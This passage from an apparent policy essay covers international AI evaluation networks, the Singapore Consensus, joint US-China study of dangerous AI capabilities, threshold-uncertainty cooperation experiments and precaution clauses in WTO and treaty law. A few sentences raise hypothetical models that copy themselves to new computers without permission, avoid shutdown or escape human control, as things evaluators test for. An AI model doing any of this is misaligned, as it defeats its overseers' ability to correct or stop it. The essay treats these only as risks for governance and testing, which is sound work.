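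In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change also suited the United States, which had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

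Members can support this work for different reasons. In a best-practice document for outside evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), as the network now abbreviates its name, presents good testing as something businesses and governments need before they adopt AI. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), said the "preliminary consensus" there reflected many of CAISI's own efforts and promised that the centre would keep advocating for American interests. A government worried about catastrophe can use the same methods to look for dangerous abilities. This incompletely theorised agreement has kept the United States involved at a time when it declined to sign the International AI Safety Report and voted against the UN's scientific panel.

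The network has survived a change of American government, and its members met in Seoul in 2026 alongside a machine-learning conference (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). There is less evidence that it has changed what governments or companies do. Its joint tests have not led to a limit on any model, and better measurement was unlikely to produce one by itself. The network's narrower purpose made cooperation easier but also made the network less relevant to catastrophic risk. For example, a common way of grading answers in Kiswahili is useful, but governments cannot use it to assess whether a model could escape human control.

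### The Singapore Consensus

Chinese researchers played a larger part in a less formal effort. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They came from universities, government institutes and companies, including leading American developers and Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities divides the work into assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and keeping control of systems after their release.

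The participants did not speak for their governments or promise money. Their most useful idea for diplomacy was to identify research that rivals could share because it gives none of them a competitive advantage, such as methods of assessing risk and of verifying what another party has done. They compared this to aviation, where competing aircraft makers exchange safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry. An updated edition followed in 2026, so the effort has lasted beyond one meeting, but it is hard to show that either edition has redirected much research.

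### Should rivals study dangerous capabilities together?

A more ambitious proposal is for rival powers, especially the United States and China, to jointly investigate dangerous AI capabilities. They might agree on a list of abilities to look for, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or copying a model to new computers without permission. Each country could then test its own companies' models using a common method and compare results, or a joint team could run the tests.

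The adversarial collaboration gives a reason to investigate jointly instead of in parallel. For each group, the most informative event would have been a change of mind among people like themselves. The median sceptic would not change their estimate at all even if leading safety researchers halved theirs. Similarly, an alarming Chinese report about American models would probably not persuade Washington, nor would an alarming American report about Chinese models persuade Beijing. Each government would find it harder to dismiss a result that its own scientists had helped produce.

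Both countries also use AI from the other's companies. In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) points out that on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. American companies use them too. Nuclear weapons stay in known places under a few governments' command, whereas a dangerous ability in a popular model could quickly become a problem in many countries. Yang therefore thinks a Cold War-style hotline would address only part of the problem.

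Secrecy is an obstacle to joint investigation. The most capable models belong to companies that guard their methods, and a thorough test may require access to a model without its safeguards. Close allies can manage this to some extent. The American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. Rivals would fear espionage, as the Soviet Union did when it resisted nuclear inspections. The institute network has largely avoided this problem by using public benchmarks and widely available models, but the most dangerous abilities may appear first in unreleased systems.

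Joint work could also spread the abilities it is meant to study. To find out whether a model can break into a power grid, testers have to help it try, and their best techniques would be useful to an attacker. A rival who saw detailed results on biological weapons might learn which steps AI makes easier. The countries could exchange methods and broad findings and keep the test questions and the models' answers to themselves, but each would then have to trust the other's account of its tests. The seismologists who prepared for a nuclear test ban had an easier task, because they could share earthquake data without revealing anything about how to build a bomb. Research on how to detect a large training run, or how to score a test consistently, is the closest equivalent and probably the best place for rivals to start.

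A government might also use joint study as an excuse for delay. AI companies would keep building more capable models during the study, much as CFC sales continued during the ozone research. Waiting for the evidence to end the argument would be a particularly poor plan, because answering the best question from 2023 should close only about a twentieth of the gap by 2030. A joint study needs a deadline for its report, and governments that fear the worst would want interim precautions. Sceptics can fairly reply that a precaution adopted for the length of a study may become permanent, as the suspension of radioactive dumping did.

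The hardest objection to answer is that more data may not address the source of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humanity, and the concerned group thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something much smarter. The two groups could also interpret the same result in opposite ways. Some concerned participants would have been reassured if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, because it would mean that the tests worked and people had been warned in time.

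The American and Soviet scientists of 1959 had the same data and still disagreed along national lines. Investigators can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand which tests count, how they will treat awkward readings and what result would qualify as dangerous. This would not reconcile their worldviews, but policy may not require that. One of the sceptics thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were much too high.

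## Experiments on cooperation when the size or threshold of a danger is unknown

If governments would respond to a 1% chance of disaster as they would to a 25% chance, they could stop arguing about the probability of an AI catastrophe and base an agreement on their shared uncertainty. They should all insure against a catastrophe because none of them can rule it out, just as homeowners insure against fires they don't expect. This argument needs no stronger premise than Bengio's statement in July 2026 that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

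However, governments can treat uncertainty as a reason to wait. *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad, 2003) gives an example from 2001, when President George W. Bush cited the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" in opposing the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The European Commission acknowledged the same gaps but called for urgent action. Shared uncertainty does not resolve this evidence dilemma.

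Insurance is also an imperfect comparison, because it covers only those who pay for it, while preventing a global catastrophe protects every country, including those that did nothing. Each country therefore has a reason to "free-ride", or leave the expense to the others. Economists have studied when uncertainty makes this problem better or worse, first with mathematical models and then with groups of students playing games for money.

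### The veil of uncertainty

In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), a book about how societies choose their constitutional rules, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people agree more easily when they cannot foresee their own gains and losses. They called this ignorance the "veil of uncertainty" and reasoned that someone who might end up in any position under a rule will tend to prefer one that is fair to everybody. The political scientist Oran Young, who had set out a theory of how governments bargain over shared resources in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), applied the idea to environmental treaties, suggesting that governments may find it easier to join a treaty before they know whether they will gain or lose from it.

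A model of acid rain in *International Cooperation Behind the Veil of Uncertainty* (Helm 1998) partly supports Young. As Kolstad describes it, two countries cooperate while they are uncertain, because each expects the same costs and benefits as the other. Once they learn their actual costs and benefits, they differ too much to cooperate. But Helm also shows that countries can use uncertainty to hide their interests. A country that would have to pay heavily for cleaner power stations, for example, could say that the science was unsettled, and its neighbours could not easily tell whether it was sincere. Helm drops the usual assumption that all countries start with the same beliefs, which makes the model more relevant to AI than most.

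Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, show that the effect of uncertainty depends on what countries are uncertain about. In their model, each country decides whether to join an agreement, and the members then cut pollution by the amount that is best for them as a group. If countries know the total benefit of the cuts but not how it will be divided among them, three join. If they learn their shares before deciding, and there are at least four countries, only the two that benefit most join. Not knowing their shares therefore helps, but it adds only one member, and most countries stay out either way.

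The result changes if countries are uncertain about the total benefit but will all receive the same share. Three countries then join whether or not they have the information, and having it leaves them better off on average because they can match their cuts to the real benefit. Side payments can also reverse the first result. Finus and Pintassilgo find that with ten or more countries, full information combined with side payments produces more total benefit than ignorance, because the members that gain most can pay the others to stay.

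The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In the 2003 draft, Kolstad found that uncertainty by itself reduced the number of countries in an agreement. In a later article, *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, Kolstad measured how hard agreement was by the side payments needed to leave every country better off, and found that uncertainty made agreement easier.

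The veil would probably not help much with a cap on AI. The United States leads in computing power, so it can already see that it would lose more than most countries from a limit on training. Governments are much less certain about how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. But that is uncertainty about the total benefit of an agreement, and in the models the veil has little value for uncertainty of that kind.

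### Four versions of a game

In these models, each extra unit of pollution does a little more harm. A catastrophe might instead come suddenly, once countries' pollution passes a certain point. Countries that do not know where that point lies face threshold uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how this affects cooperation. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each group played one of four versions of a game, with ten groups per version. The game was designed with climate change in mind, but the players were not told this.

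Each player had €11 to spend on up to 20 poker chips, ten of which cost €0.10 each and ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost around €15. Players also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody could finish the game owing money.

Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone could see the proposals and pledges, but nobody had to keep to them. The students practised five times with different partners and then played once for real money. In one version they did not know the size of the loss, in another they did not know the number of chips needed, and in a third they knew neither. A computerised spinning wheel chose the unknown values after the players had bought their chips, and every value in the stated range was equally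 likely.

| Version | Chips needed | Loss per player | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything known | 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Damage unknown | 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Threshold unknown | 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both unknown | 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Eight groups succeeded when the damage was uncertain and ten when it was known, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both failures, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. By contrast, all 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold failed. Sixteen of them bought too few chips to have any chance of success, and the other four had chances of between 7% and 20% but lost the spin of the wheel.

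When players knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was unknown, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged, although the average pledge was slightly higher, at 15.8 chips. The questionnaires suggest that players made proposals partly to encourage others to buy chips. Only 29% proposed 200 chips, the number that would have made the group safe, and some thought a lower target would be more credible.

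### Why the unknown threshold mattered so much

Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each. The tenth player can reach the threshold by also buying 15. Ten cheap chips and five expensive ones cost €6 and pay the player back 15 × €0.05 = €0.75, so the net cost is €5.25. A player who buys nothing saves this money but loses €15. The last chip alone costs €1 and prevents the entire loss. The same reasoning holds when the damage is unknown, since even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than €5.25.

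But if nobody else buys chips, one player cannot reach 150 and does best to buy none. The group can therefore settle on either success or failure, and players only have to trust one another enough to choose success. Economists call this a coordination game. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) sets out the theory and finds that treaties can easily achieve this coordination if avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs.

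Now suppose that the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of *R* chips. Each additional chip within the range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*R*, so it lowers a player's expected loss by *X*/*R*, where *X* is the full loss. With *X* = €15 and *R* = 100,

*X* / *R* = €15 / 100 = €0.15.

Including the usual €0.05, a chip that costs €1 returns €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 to the group. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each player does best by not buying chips even though everyone would be better off if they all bought them. Each player would go home with €30 if all ten bought every chip, and with €16 if nobody bought any.

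Even the cheap chips stop being worthwhile unless somebody buys expensive ones. The group has 100 cheap chips, which is only enough to reach the bottom of the range, where catastrophe is still certain, so each one costs €0.10 and returns €0.05. The theory therefore predicts that self-interested players will buy nothing. In the version where only the threshold was unknown, 30% of the students bought no chips and 36% bought exactly ten. Overall, the students contributed more than the theory predicted, but too little to prevent the loss.

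### Narrower ranges and repeated play

According to this reasoning, cooperation should return if the range becomes narrow enough. If a chip costs *c* and pays its buyer *b*, an expensive chip is worth buying when *X*/*R* + *b* is at least *c*, or

*R* ≤ *X* / (*c* − *b*) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips,

provided that the other players do their part. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), which reports on 500 students. The first and last rows below match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups.

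| Chips needed | Buyer's expected gain from an expensive chip (cost €1) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the last chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145–155, the six groups that were not completely safe still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. When the range was 140–160, every group failed. Better science might therefore do nothing for cooperation for years and then suddenly make it possible, if estimates of the threshold ever become precise enough.

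*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested the idea in a longer game, where players could see and respond to what others had done. The 240 participants, mostly young adults, were recruited from the University of Western Australia and played in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund finished below the threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range.

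| Threshold | Average paid by the group | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120, known | $119.00 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101.40 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109.40 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124.20 | 61% |

Groups facing the narrowest range paid significantly more after the warning, but the improvement from 42% to 61% could have been due to chance. These groups could have made themselves completely safe by paying $132, or $22 per member, but most aimed for about $120, and only two of the ten groups reached $132.

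The results of Hurlstone and colleagues are more encouraging than their description of threshold uncertainty as a serious obstacle to cooperation. They calculate that groups facing the full $0–240 range of possible thresholds would have done best collectively by paying about $107, because complete safety would have taken all their money. The groups paid $101, far more than the $11 expected if members had acted only out of self-interest. They still faced a high risk of catastrophe, mainly because safety was so expensive. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, by contrast, when a group failed to buy the chips, all its members were worse off than if they had bought them.

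The two studies also differ on how precise a warning has to be. The ranges of $108–132 and 135–165 chips both extend 10% either side of their midpoints, but groups had a 61% chance of success with the first and none with the second. The precision needed depends on the costs and losses in each game, as the formula implies, so neither study provides a target for climate scientists or AI researchers.

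### Student groups and states

Students playing for about the price of a meal are a doubtful model for governments. All but one of the 20 comparable studies that Barrett and Dannenberg list also used students. But Barrett and Dannenberg's result depends mainly on incentives, and a finance ministry is at least as able as a student to work out when a measure costs more than it returns. Students who disliked risk behaved no differently from the others, so the result does not seem to depend on unusual attitudes to risk.

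The restrictions on the players are a more serious problem. They were anonymous, had identical resources and could communicate only by typing two numbers. Diplomats can talk for years, sign binding treaties and punish countries that break them. In earlier experiments, communication worked best when small groups talked face to face, and letting players punish one another also helped. However, rival states might do worse than students in one respect, because a government, unlike the players, may welcome a loss that hurts its rival more.

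Climate diplomacy fits the experiments fairly well. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments agreed to keep warming below 2 °C and then pledged cuts that were too small to achieve it. The groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments likewise proposed more than they pledged and pledged more than they paid. But cutting emissions is expensive, and governments might have fallen short even if they had known the threshold exactly.

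A warning of catastrophe can still be useful when the threshold is uncertain. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was no threshold. An agreement based on an uncertain threshold might therefore get governments to act, though not enough to be safe.

### Which kind of uncertainty AI involves

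Part of the disagreement about AI is over how much damage a catastrophe would do. On this evidence, governments could cooperate without settling that question, as long as they all thought that even the smallest plausible loss would exceed the cost of preventing it.

The finding that cooperation survives uncertainty about the size of the damage doesn't extend to a dispute as wide as the one about AI, where people disagree about whether any catastrophe will happen. In the 2012 game, everyone knew that missing the threshold would cost them money, and they all had the same information about how much. With a known threshold and a net cost of €5.25, a player who doubted the loss was real would contribute only if they put the chance of losing the €15 at 35% or more (5.25/15). A few such sceptics could leave the whole group short of the threshold.

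AI also involves threshold uncertainty, and more of it than the games did. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be before people could permanently lose control of it, and researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how far away that point is. A country that cancels one training run certainly gives up the commercial and military benefits but cannot tell whether that run would have made any difference, much like a player deciding whether to buy an expensive chip. The players, however, knew the range of possible thresholds and the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that studies disagree about whether groups do worse when they do not know the odds.

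The games also differ from AI in how the danger arises. Players' chips are added together, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. With AI, a single reckless developer might cause the catastrophe however careful the others were. A leading country therefore has less opportunity to free-ride, because its own restraint may be indispensable, but restraint is also pointless for the others if that country refuses to join.

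The size of the possible loss is a reason for some optimism, because the widest range at which cooperation can hold, *X* / (*c* − *b*), grows with the loss *X*. If players in the 2012 game had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, each would have had reason to buy every chip as long as the others did, even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. Human extinction would be a far greater loss than the cost of delaying an AI model. But a government that thinks extinction very unlikely will multiply that loss by a very small probability. Whether it should cooperate then depends on its estimate of the risk, which the argument from shared uncertainty was supposed to make unnecessary.

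Governments can change these incentives by adding their own penalty. Both research teams cite the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members as an example. Members of an AI agreement could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips or AI services to countries that stayed out. This would put more pressure on small countries than on the United States or China, and an agreement without those two would achieve little.

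## Precaution clauses in trade disputes and treaties

For decades, governments have made laws that acknowledge their shared uncertainty about a danger, usually through the precautionary principle, the idea that people should not wait for proof of serious harm before trying to prevent it. The ozone treaties and the ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea relied on versions of this principle. In the 1990s it spread to agreements on trade, climate, fisheries and genetically modified crops. Judges then had to decide what it required of governments that disagreed about a danger. Their rulings show how much an agreement can achieve when the parties agree only that they are uncertain.

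### Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration

The best-known precaution clause comes from the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under Principle 15, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used" to justify delaying cost-effective environmental protection where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". According to GDRC's commentary *The Rio Declaration*, this was the first time governments had codified the precautionary approach worldwide.

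The declaration is not binding, and its qualifiers leave governments a great deal of freedom. The threat has to be serious or irreversible, the measures have to be cost-effective, and states apply the approach "according to their capabilities". Principle 15 rules out only the lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for delay, so a government can still postpone action because it is expensive or because other countries should go first. A government may not insist on certainty about *p*, the probability used in the first section, but the text sets no threshold for how large *p* must be before action is worth its cost. Governments that put *p* at 0.1% and at 25% could both sign and then behave quite differently.

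### The WTO's rules on food, animals and plants

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which began work in 1995, has stricter rules about evidence. Governments can use health regulations to shield their farmers from foreign competition, and the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* is meant to prevent this. Under Article 5.1, members must base their measures on an assessment of the risks to human, animal or plant life or health. They may still aim for more safety than international standards provide.

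Article 5.7 is the agreement's precaution clause. When the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, a government can adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, but it must look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time.

Unlike Principle 15, these rules came with a court-like system for settling disputes. A panel hears each complaint, and for the WTO's first 25 years or so either side could appeal to a standing Appellate Body. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate by raising tariffs on an amount of trade equal to what it has lost.

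### The ban on hormone-treated beef

Many American and Canadian farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Union (EU) began restricting the practice in 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2014). From 1989 it also banned imports of meat from treated cattle. The United States and Canada considered the meat safe and challenged the ban at the WTO in 1996. The case concerned three natural and three synthetic hormones. It is known as *EC–Hormones* because the EU appeared in WTO cases of the period as the European Communities, or EC.

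The EU argued that precaution had become a general rule of international law, so scientists did not all have to agree that a risk existed. The United States replied that precaution was more an "approach" than a "principle". In its 1998 ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to settle the question, calling it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to try. It held that precaution, whatever its legal status, did not override the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment. The EU had told the panel it was not relying on Article 5.7, presumably because it wanted a permanent ban and did not want to concede that its evidence was insufficient.

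In other respects the Appellate Body gave cautious governments a lot of room. A risk assessment need not show that the danger exceeds a minimum size, and it can cover farmers' misuse of a drug as well as what happens in a laboratory. A government can also rely on a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected. The last point matters most for agreements without expert consensus, because a government does not have to wait for the majority.

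The EU lost because its evidence did not support its ban. Several of the reports it cited had concluded that the hormones were safe when farmers followed good practice. Others showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general but had not studied residues in meat. One scientist advising the panel, George Lucier, estimated the added cancer risk at between zero and one in a million, but he had not studied residues either. There was almost no evidence on the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate. The United States and Canada knew of data but declined to submit them because they were confidential. The EU lost on this hormone too, so a government that has to justify its caution can be at a disadvantage when companies in another country hold the evidence.

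The EU had until 13 May 1999 to comply. On 12 May it announced that it could not lift the ban, according to the WTO's later ruling *United States* (2008). Arbitrators then calculated how much trade each country was losing per year because of the ban. From 26 July 1999 the United States could retaliate against $116.8 million of European exports and Canada against 11.3 million Canadian dollars; the European Commission's *WT/DS48* gives the same figures. Within a week both had imposed 100% duties on a range of European goods. The American list included Roquefort cheese, which had no connection to the dispute over hormones in beef.

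The EU kept the ban and commissioned 17 studies. In 2003 it adopted a law that permanently banned one hormone, oestradiol-17β, which it considered the most dangerous. It banned the other five only provisionally, which brought them under Article 5.7. The United States and Canada saw no reason to lift their duties, and the dispute returned to the WTO.

The United States and the EU settled their dispute over hormone-treated beef in May 2009 without resolving their scientific disagreement. In announcing the agreement, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2009) still described the beef as "perfectly safe to eat". The EU would admit 20,000 tons a year of high-quality beef from untreated cattle without duty. In the fourth year the quota could rise to 45,000 tons, and the United States would then suspend all its retaliatory duties. If either side asked for a new WTO panel, the panel could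 work until it was ready to issue its interim report, and both governments would then tell it not to issue the report.

This was an incompletely theorised agreement, since each government could accept the quota without changing its mind about hormones. It has lasted reasonably well. The European Parliament (2019) described the 2009 deal as an interim solution, and in 2019 the two sides revised it to reserve most of the quota for American farmers. The ban outlasted a legal defeat and more than a decade of sanctions. But the original case remained formally open, and USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)* lists it as "Pending".

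### Japan's fruit and the conditions for provisional measures

In 1997 the United States complained about Japan's rules on imported fruit and nuts. As the WTO's *Japan* summarises the complaint, Japan required exporters to test a pest treatment separately on each variety of a product, even after it had worked on other varieties. An exporter who had shown that fumigation killed moths on one kind of apple had to start again with the next. Japan relied on Article 5.7 in this case, which is known as *Japan–Agricultural Products*. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body set out four conditions for a provisional measure:

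1. The relevant scientific evidence must be insufficient.
2. The government must base the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It must seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It must review the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A measure that fails any one of these conditions breaks the rule. Japan failed the conditions on research and review. None of the information it had collected addressed the central question of whether differences between varieties made the treatment less effective. This would have been fairly easy to find out, so four years after the agreement took effect, Japan had taken too long. Japan dropped the requirement at the end of 1999.

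Lang (2008) argues that if a government had good reason to adopt a provisional measure and then neglected the research, the WTO should require it to do the research instead of striking down the measure. The argument is reasonable, because the danger remains even when officials are slow to study it. But a government with a protectionist motive would have little reason to hurry if the only penalty were an order to do what it had already promised.

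Japan was soon back before the WTO's Appellate Body over fire blight, a bacterial disease that kills apple and pear trees. It required American growers to inspect their orchards repeatedly and surround them with buffer zones. Japan argued that Article 5.7 should cover "unresolved uncertainty", meaning questions that science had not settled despite extensive research. The Appellate Body disagreed in *Japan–Apples* (2003). A government can use Article 5.7 when there is too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment, which is different from scientists being uncertain. About 200 years of studies and experience indicated that the risk from mature, healthy apples was negligible. Japan revised its restrictions, lost again, and abandoned most of them in 2005.

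The Appellate Body accepted that evidence could be insufficient even where scientists had done a lot of research, if that research had not produced reliable results. But a government cannot keep a product out solely because of the doubt that remains about almost everything. Prevost (2005) concludes that the rulings up to *Japan–Apples* confined precaution in this agreement almost entirely to Article 5.7, where it must meet conditions that are "rigorous, yet realistic".

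### Genetically modified crops

The next case, *EC–Biotech*, involved a technology on which the public and many scientists disagreed. Between June 1999 and August 2003 the EU approved no new genetically modified crops. Several member governments had made clear that they would block approvals, although the EU had passed no law against granting them. Six countries had also banned individual crops that the EU had approved earlier. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged both the halt in approvals and the national bans.

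The panel ruled mostly in their favour in 2006, and nobody appealed. It found that the halt had caused "undue delay" in approvals, a procedural breach, and did not decide whether the crops were safe. The national bans failed on more substantive grounds, because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed the crops and found no reason to ban them. The evidence was therefore sufficient for a risk assessment, so Article 5.7 did not apply. Like the Appellate Body before it, the panel declined to decide whether precaution was a general rule of international law.

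The EU had resumed approvals in 2004, before the ruling. The national bans were harder to remove, and in 2015 the EU changed its law to let member countries ban the cultivation of approved crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy. More than half of them used this power for at least part of their territory, without having to claim that the crops were dangerous. This suggests that scientific uncertainty had not been the main objection for many governments.

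### The softer ruling of 2008

The hormones dispute returned to the WTO's Appellate Body in 2008, in a case usually called *Continued Suspension*. The panel had held that, where international standards already existed, a government needed a "critical mass" of new evidence that overturned the basic understanding of a hazard. The Appellate Body rejected this test as too demanding. It held that new findings need only cast doubt on whether the evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment of the risk, even if they do not displace the old ones.

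One example in the ruling is a test for oestradiol, published in 1994, that was about 100 times as sensitive as earlier methods. It indicated that young children naturally have much less of the hormone than previously thought. If so, a small amount in meat might have a greater effect on them. One of the panel's experts agreed that children's levels were probably lower than once believed but thought the test was not yet properly validated. Such a finding counted for little under the panel's standard, but under the Appellate Body's it might be enough to reopen a question that scientists had considered closed.

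The Appellate Body also decided that a government's chosen level of safety can affect whether the evidence is sufficient, since a government that accepts less risk may need answers to questions that others can ignore. But it kept the distinction from *Japan–Apples* that scientific controversy alone does not make evidence insufficient. A government must identify the gaps in the evidence and explain how it intends to fill them.

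The panel had also compromised its impartiality by consulting two scientific advisers with ties to the international committee whose safety assessments the EU was disputing. For this and other reasons, the Appellate Body overturned the findings against the EU's new law. The facts were too contested for it to rule on whether the ban was legal, so it left the American and Canadian duties in place. The EU's trade spokesman, in The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*, said the ruling would strengthen governments' ability to protect their citizens. The American Farm Bureau Federation called it mixed.

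| Case | Who won | What happened to the measure |
|---|---|---|
| *EC–Hormones* (1998) | United States and Canada | The EU kept the ban and accepted sanctions |
| *Japan–Agricultural Products* (1999) | United States | Japan dropped it the same year |
| *Japan–Apples* (2003) | United States | Japan abandoned most of it in 2005 |
| *EC–Biotech* (2006) | United States, Canada and Argentina, on most points | The EU had already resumed approvals; many countries kept or replaced their bans |
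| *Continued Suspension* (2008) | Neither side clearly | The EU kept the ban, and the American and Canadian duties stayed in place |

No government that defended a precautionary measure in these disputes won outright. Whether the measure survived seems to have depended less on the ruling than on how much the government wanted to keep it. Japan had little at stake in a testing rule for walnuts, while hormones and genetically modified crops were unpopular with European voters.

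The agreement still had some effect while its members disagreed about the science. Japan changed its behaviour, and the hormones dispute never grew into a wider trade war because arbitrators had limited the retaliation allowed against the EU. The United States and the EU could carry on trading almost everything else.

### Three treaty clauses compared

At the WTO, governments use precaution to defend trade restrictions, whereas most precaution clauses in environmental treaties are meant to stop governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Three environmental treaties from the same decade show how much a clause's effect depends on its wording.

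| Treaty | What the clause covers | What uncertainty means for governments | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention (1992), Article 3 | All causes of climate change | They "should" not use it to postpone precautions | Each government for itself |
| Fish Stocks Agreement (1995), Article 6 | Fishing of stocks that migrate or cross national limits | They must be more cautious | Regional fisheries bodies, with compulsory dispute settlement |
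| Cartagena Protocol (2000), Article 10 | First imports of living modified organisms, such as seeds, for release into the environment | They may restrict or refuse an import | The importing government |

The precaution clause in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change closely follows Principle 15, but uses "should" instead of "shall". It covers almost every part of a modern economy and specifies no cut in emissions. The United States had ratified the convention by the end of 1992, yet President George W. Bush cited incomplete science when he opposed the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, as the previous section described. The clause was written to exclude an excuse much like this, but no other country had a practical way to hold the United States to it. The convention also established the meetings and reporting from which later climate agreements grew, but these would have worked equally well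 without the precaution clause.

Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an exporter of modified seeds must notify the importing country and wait for its consent. The importer can refuse if it lacks enough information to know how much harm the organism might do to biodiversity. The threat doesn't have to be serious or irreversible, and the restriction doesn't have to be cost-effective. The importer can also require the exporter to pay for the risk assessment. An exporter with new evidence can ask for a review, and the importer must answer within 90 days.

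The protocol helped many developing countries set up systems for assessing modified crops, but it has been weakest against major exporters of those crops, where it was most needed. Three of them, the United States, Canada and Argentina, never joined, so the *EC–Biotech* panel did not have to take the protocol into account, even though the EU belonged to it. The protocol's negotiators had also avoided the question of which treaty should prevail in a conflict. They wrote in the preamble that the protocol did not change rights under other agreements, but also that it was not subordinate to them.

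In the Fish Stocks Agreement, governments went furthest in turning precaution into specific rules. For each stock, they must set "reference points", such as a minimum size for the breeding population, and decide in advance what they will do if the stock falls below it. When information is poor, they set provisional reference points and revise them as they learn more. For a new fishery, they must keep catches low until they have enough data to judge whether it is sustainable. Fisheries scientists can therefore agree on what action a low estimate requires even when they disagree about how many fish there are.

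Governments later applied the same approach to the central Arctic Ocean, where hardly anyone had fished. As the ice retreated, nine countries and the EU agreed in 2018 not to allow commercial fishing in its international waters for at least 16 years while they studied the ecosystem together. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and the agreement has stayed in force since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The governments gave up little, because no company had a fishing business there. They would have lost this advantage if they had waited for evidence of damage.

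### Court rulings on precaution

Other courts have been more willing than the WTO to give precaution legal force. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop a Japanese programme of experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. All three countries agreed that the stock was at its lowest recorded level but disagreed about whether it was recovering. Japan said the extra catch would provide data to settle the question. Australia and New Zealand feared that the research would further deplete the stock.

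The Tribunal admitted that it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but it told the three countries to act "with prudence and caution" and ordered them to stay within the catch limits they had last agreed, counting any experimental fishing towards those limits. Because all three had already accepted these limits, the Tribunal did not need to settle the scientific dispute. The order did not use the words "precautionary principle", although some of the judges discussed it in separate opinions.

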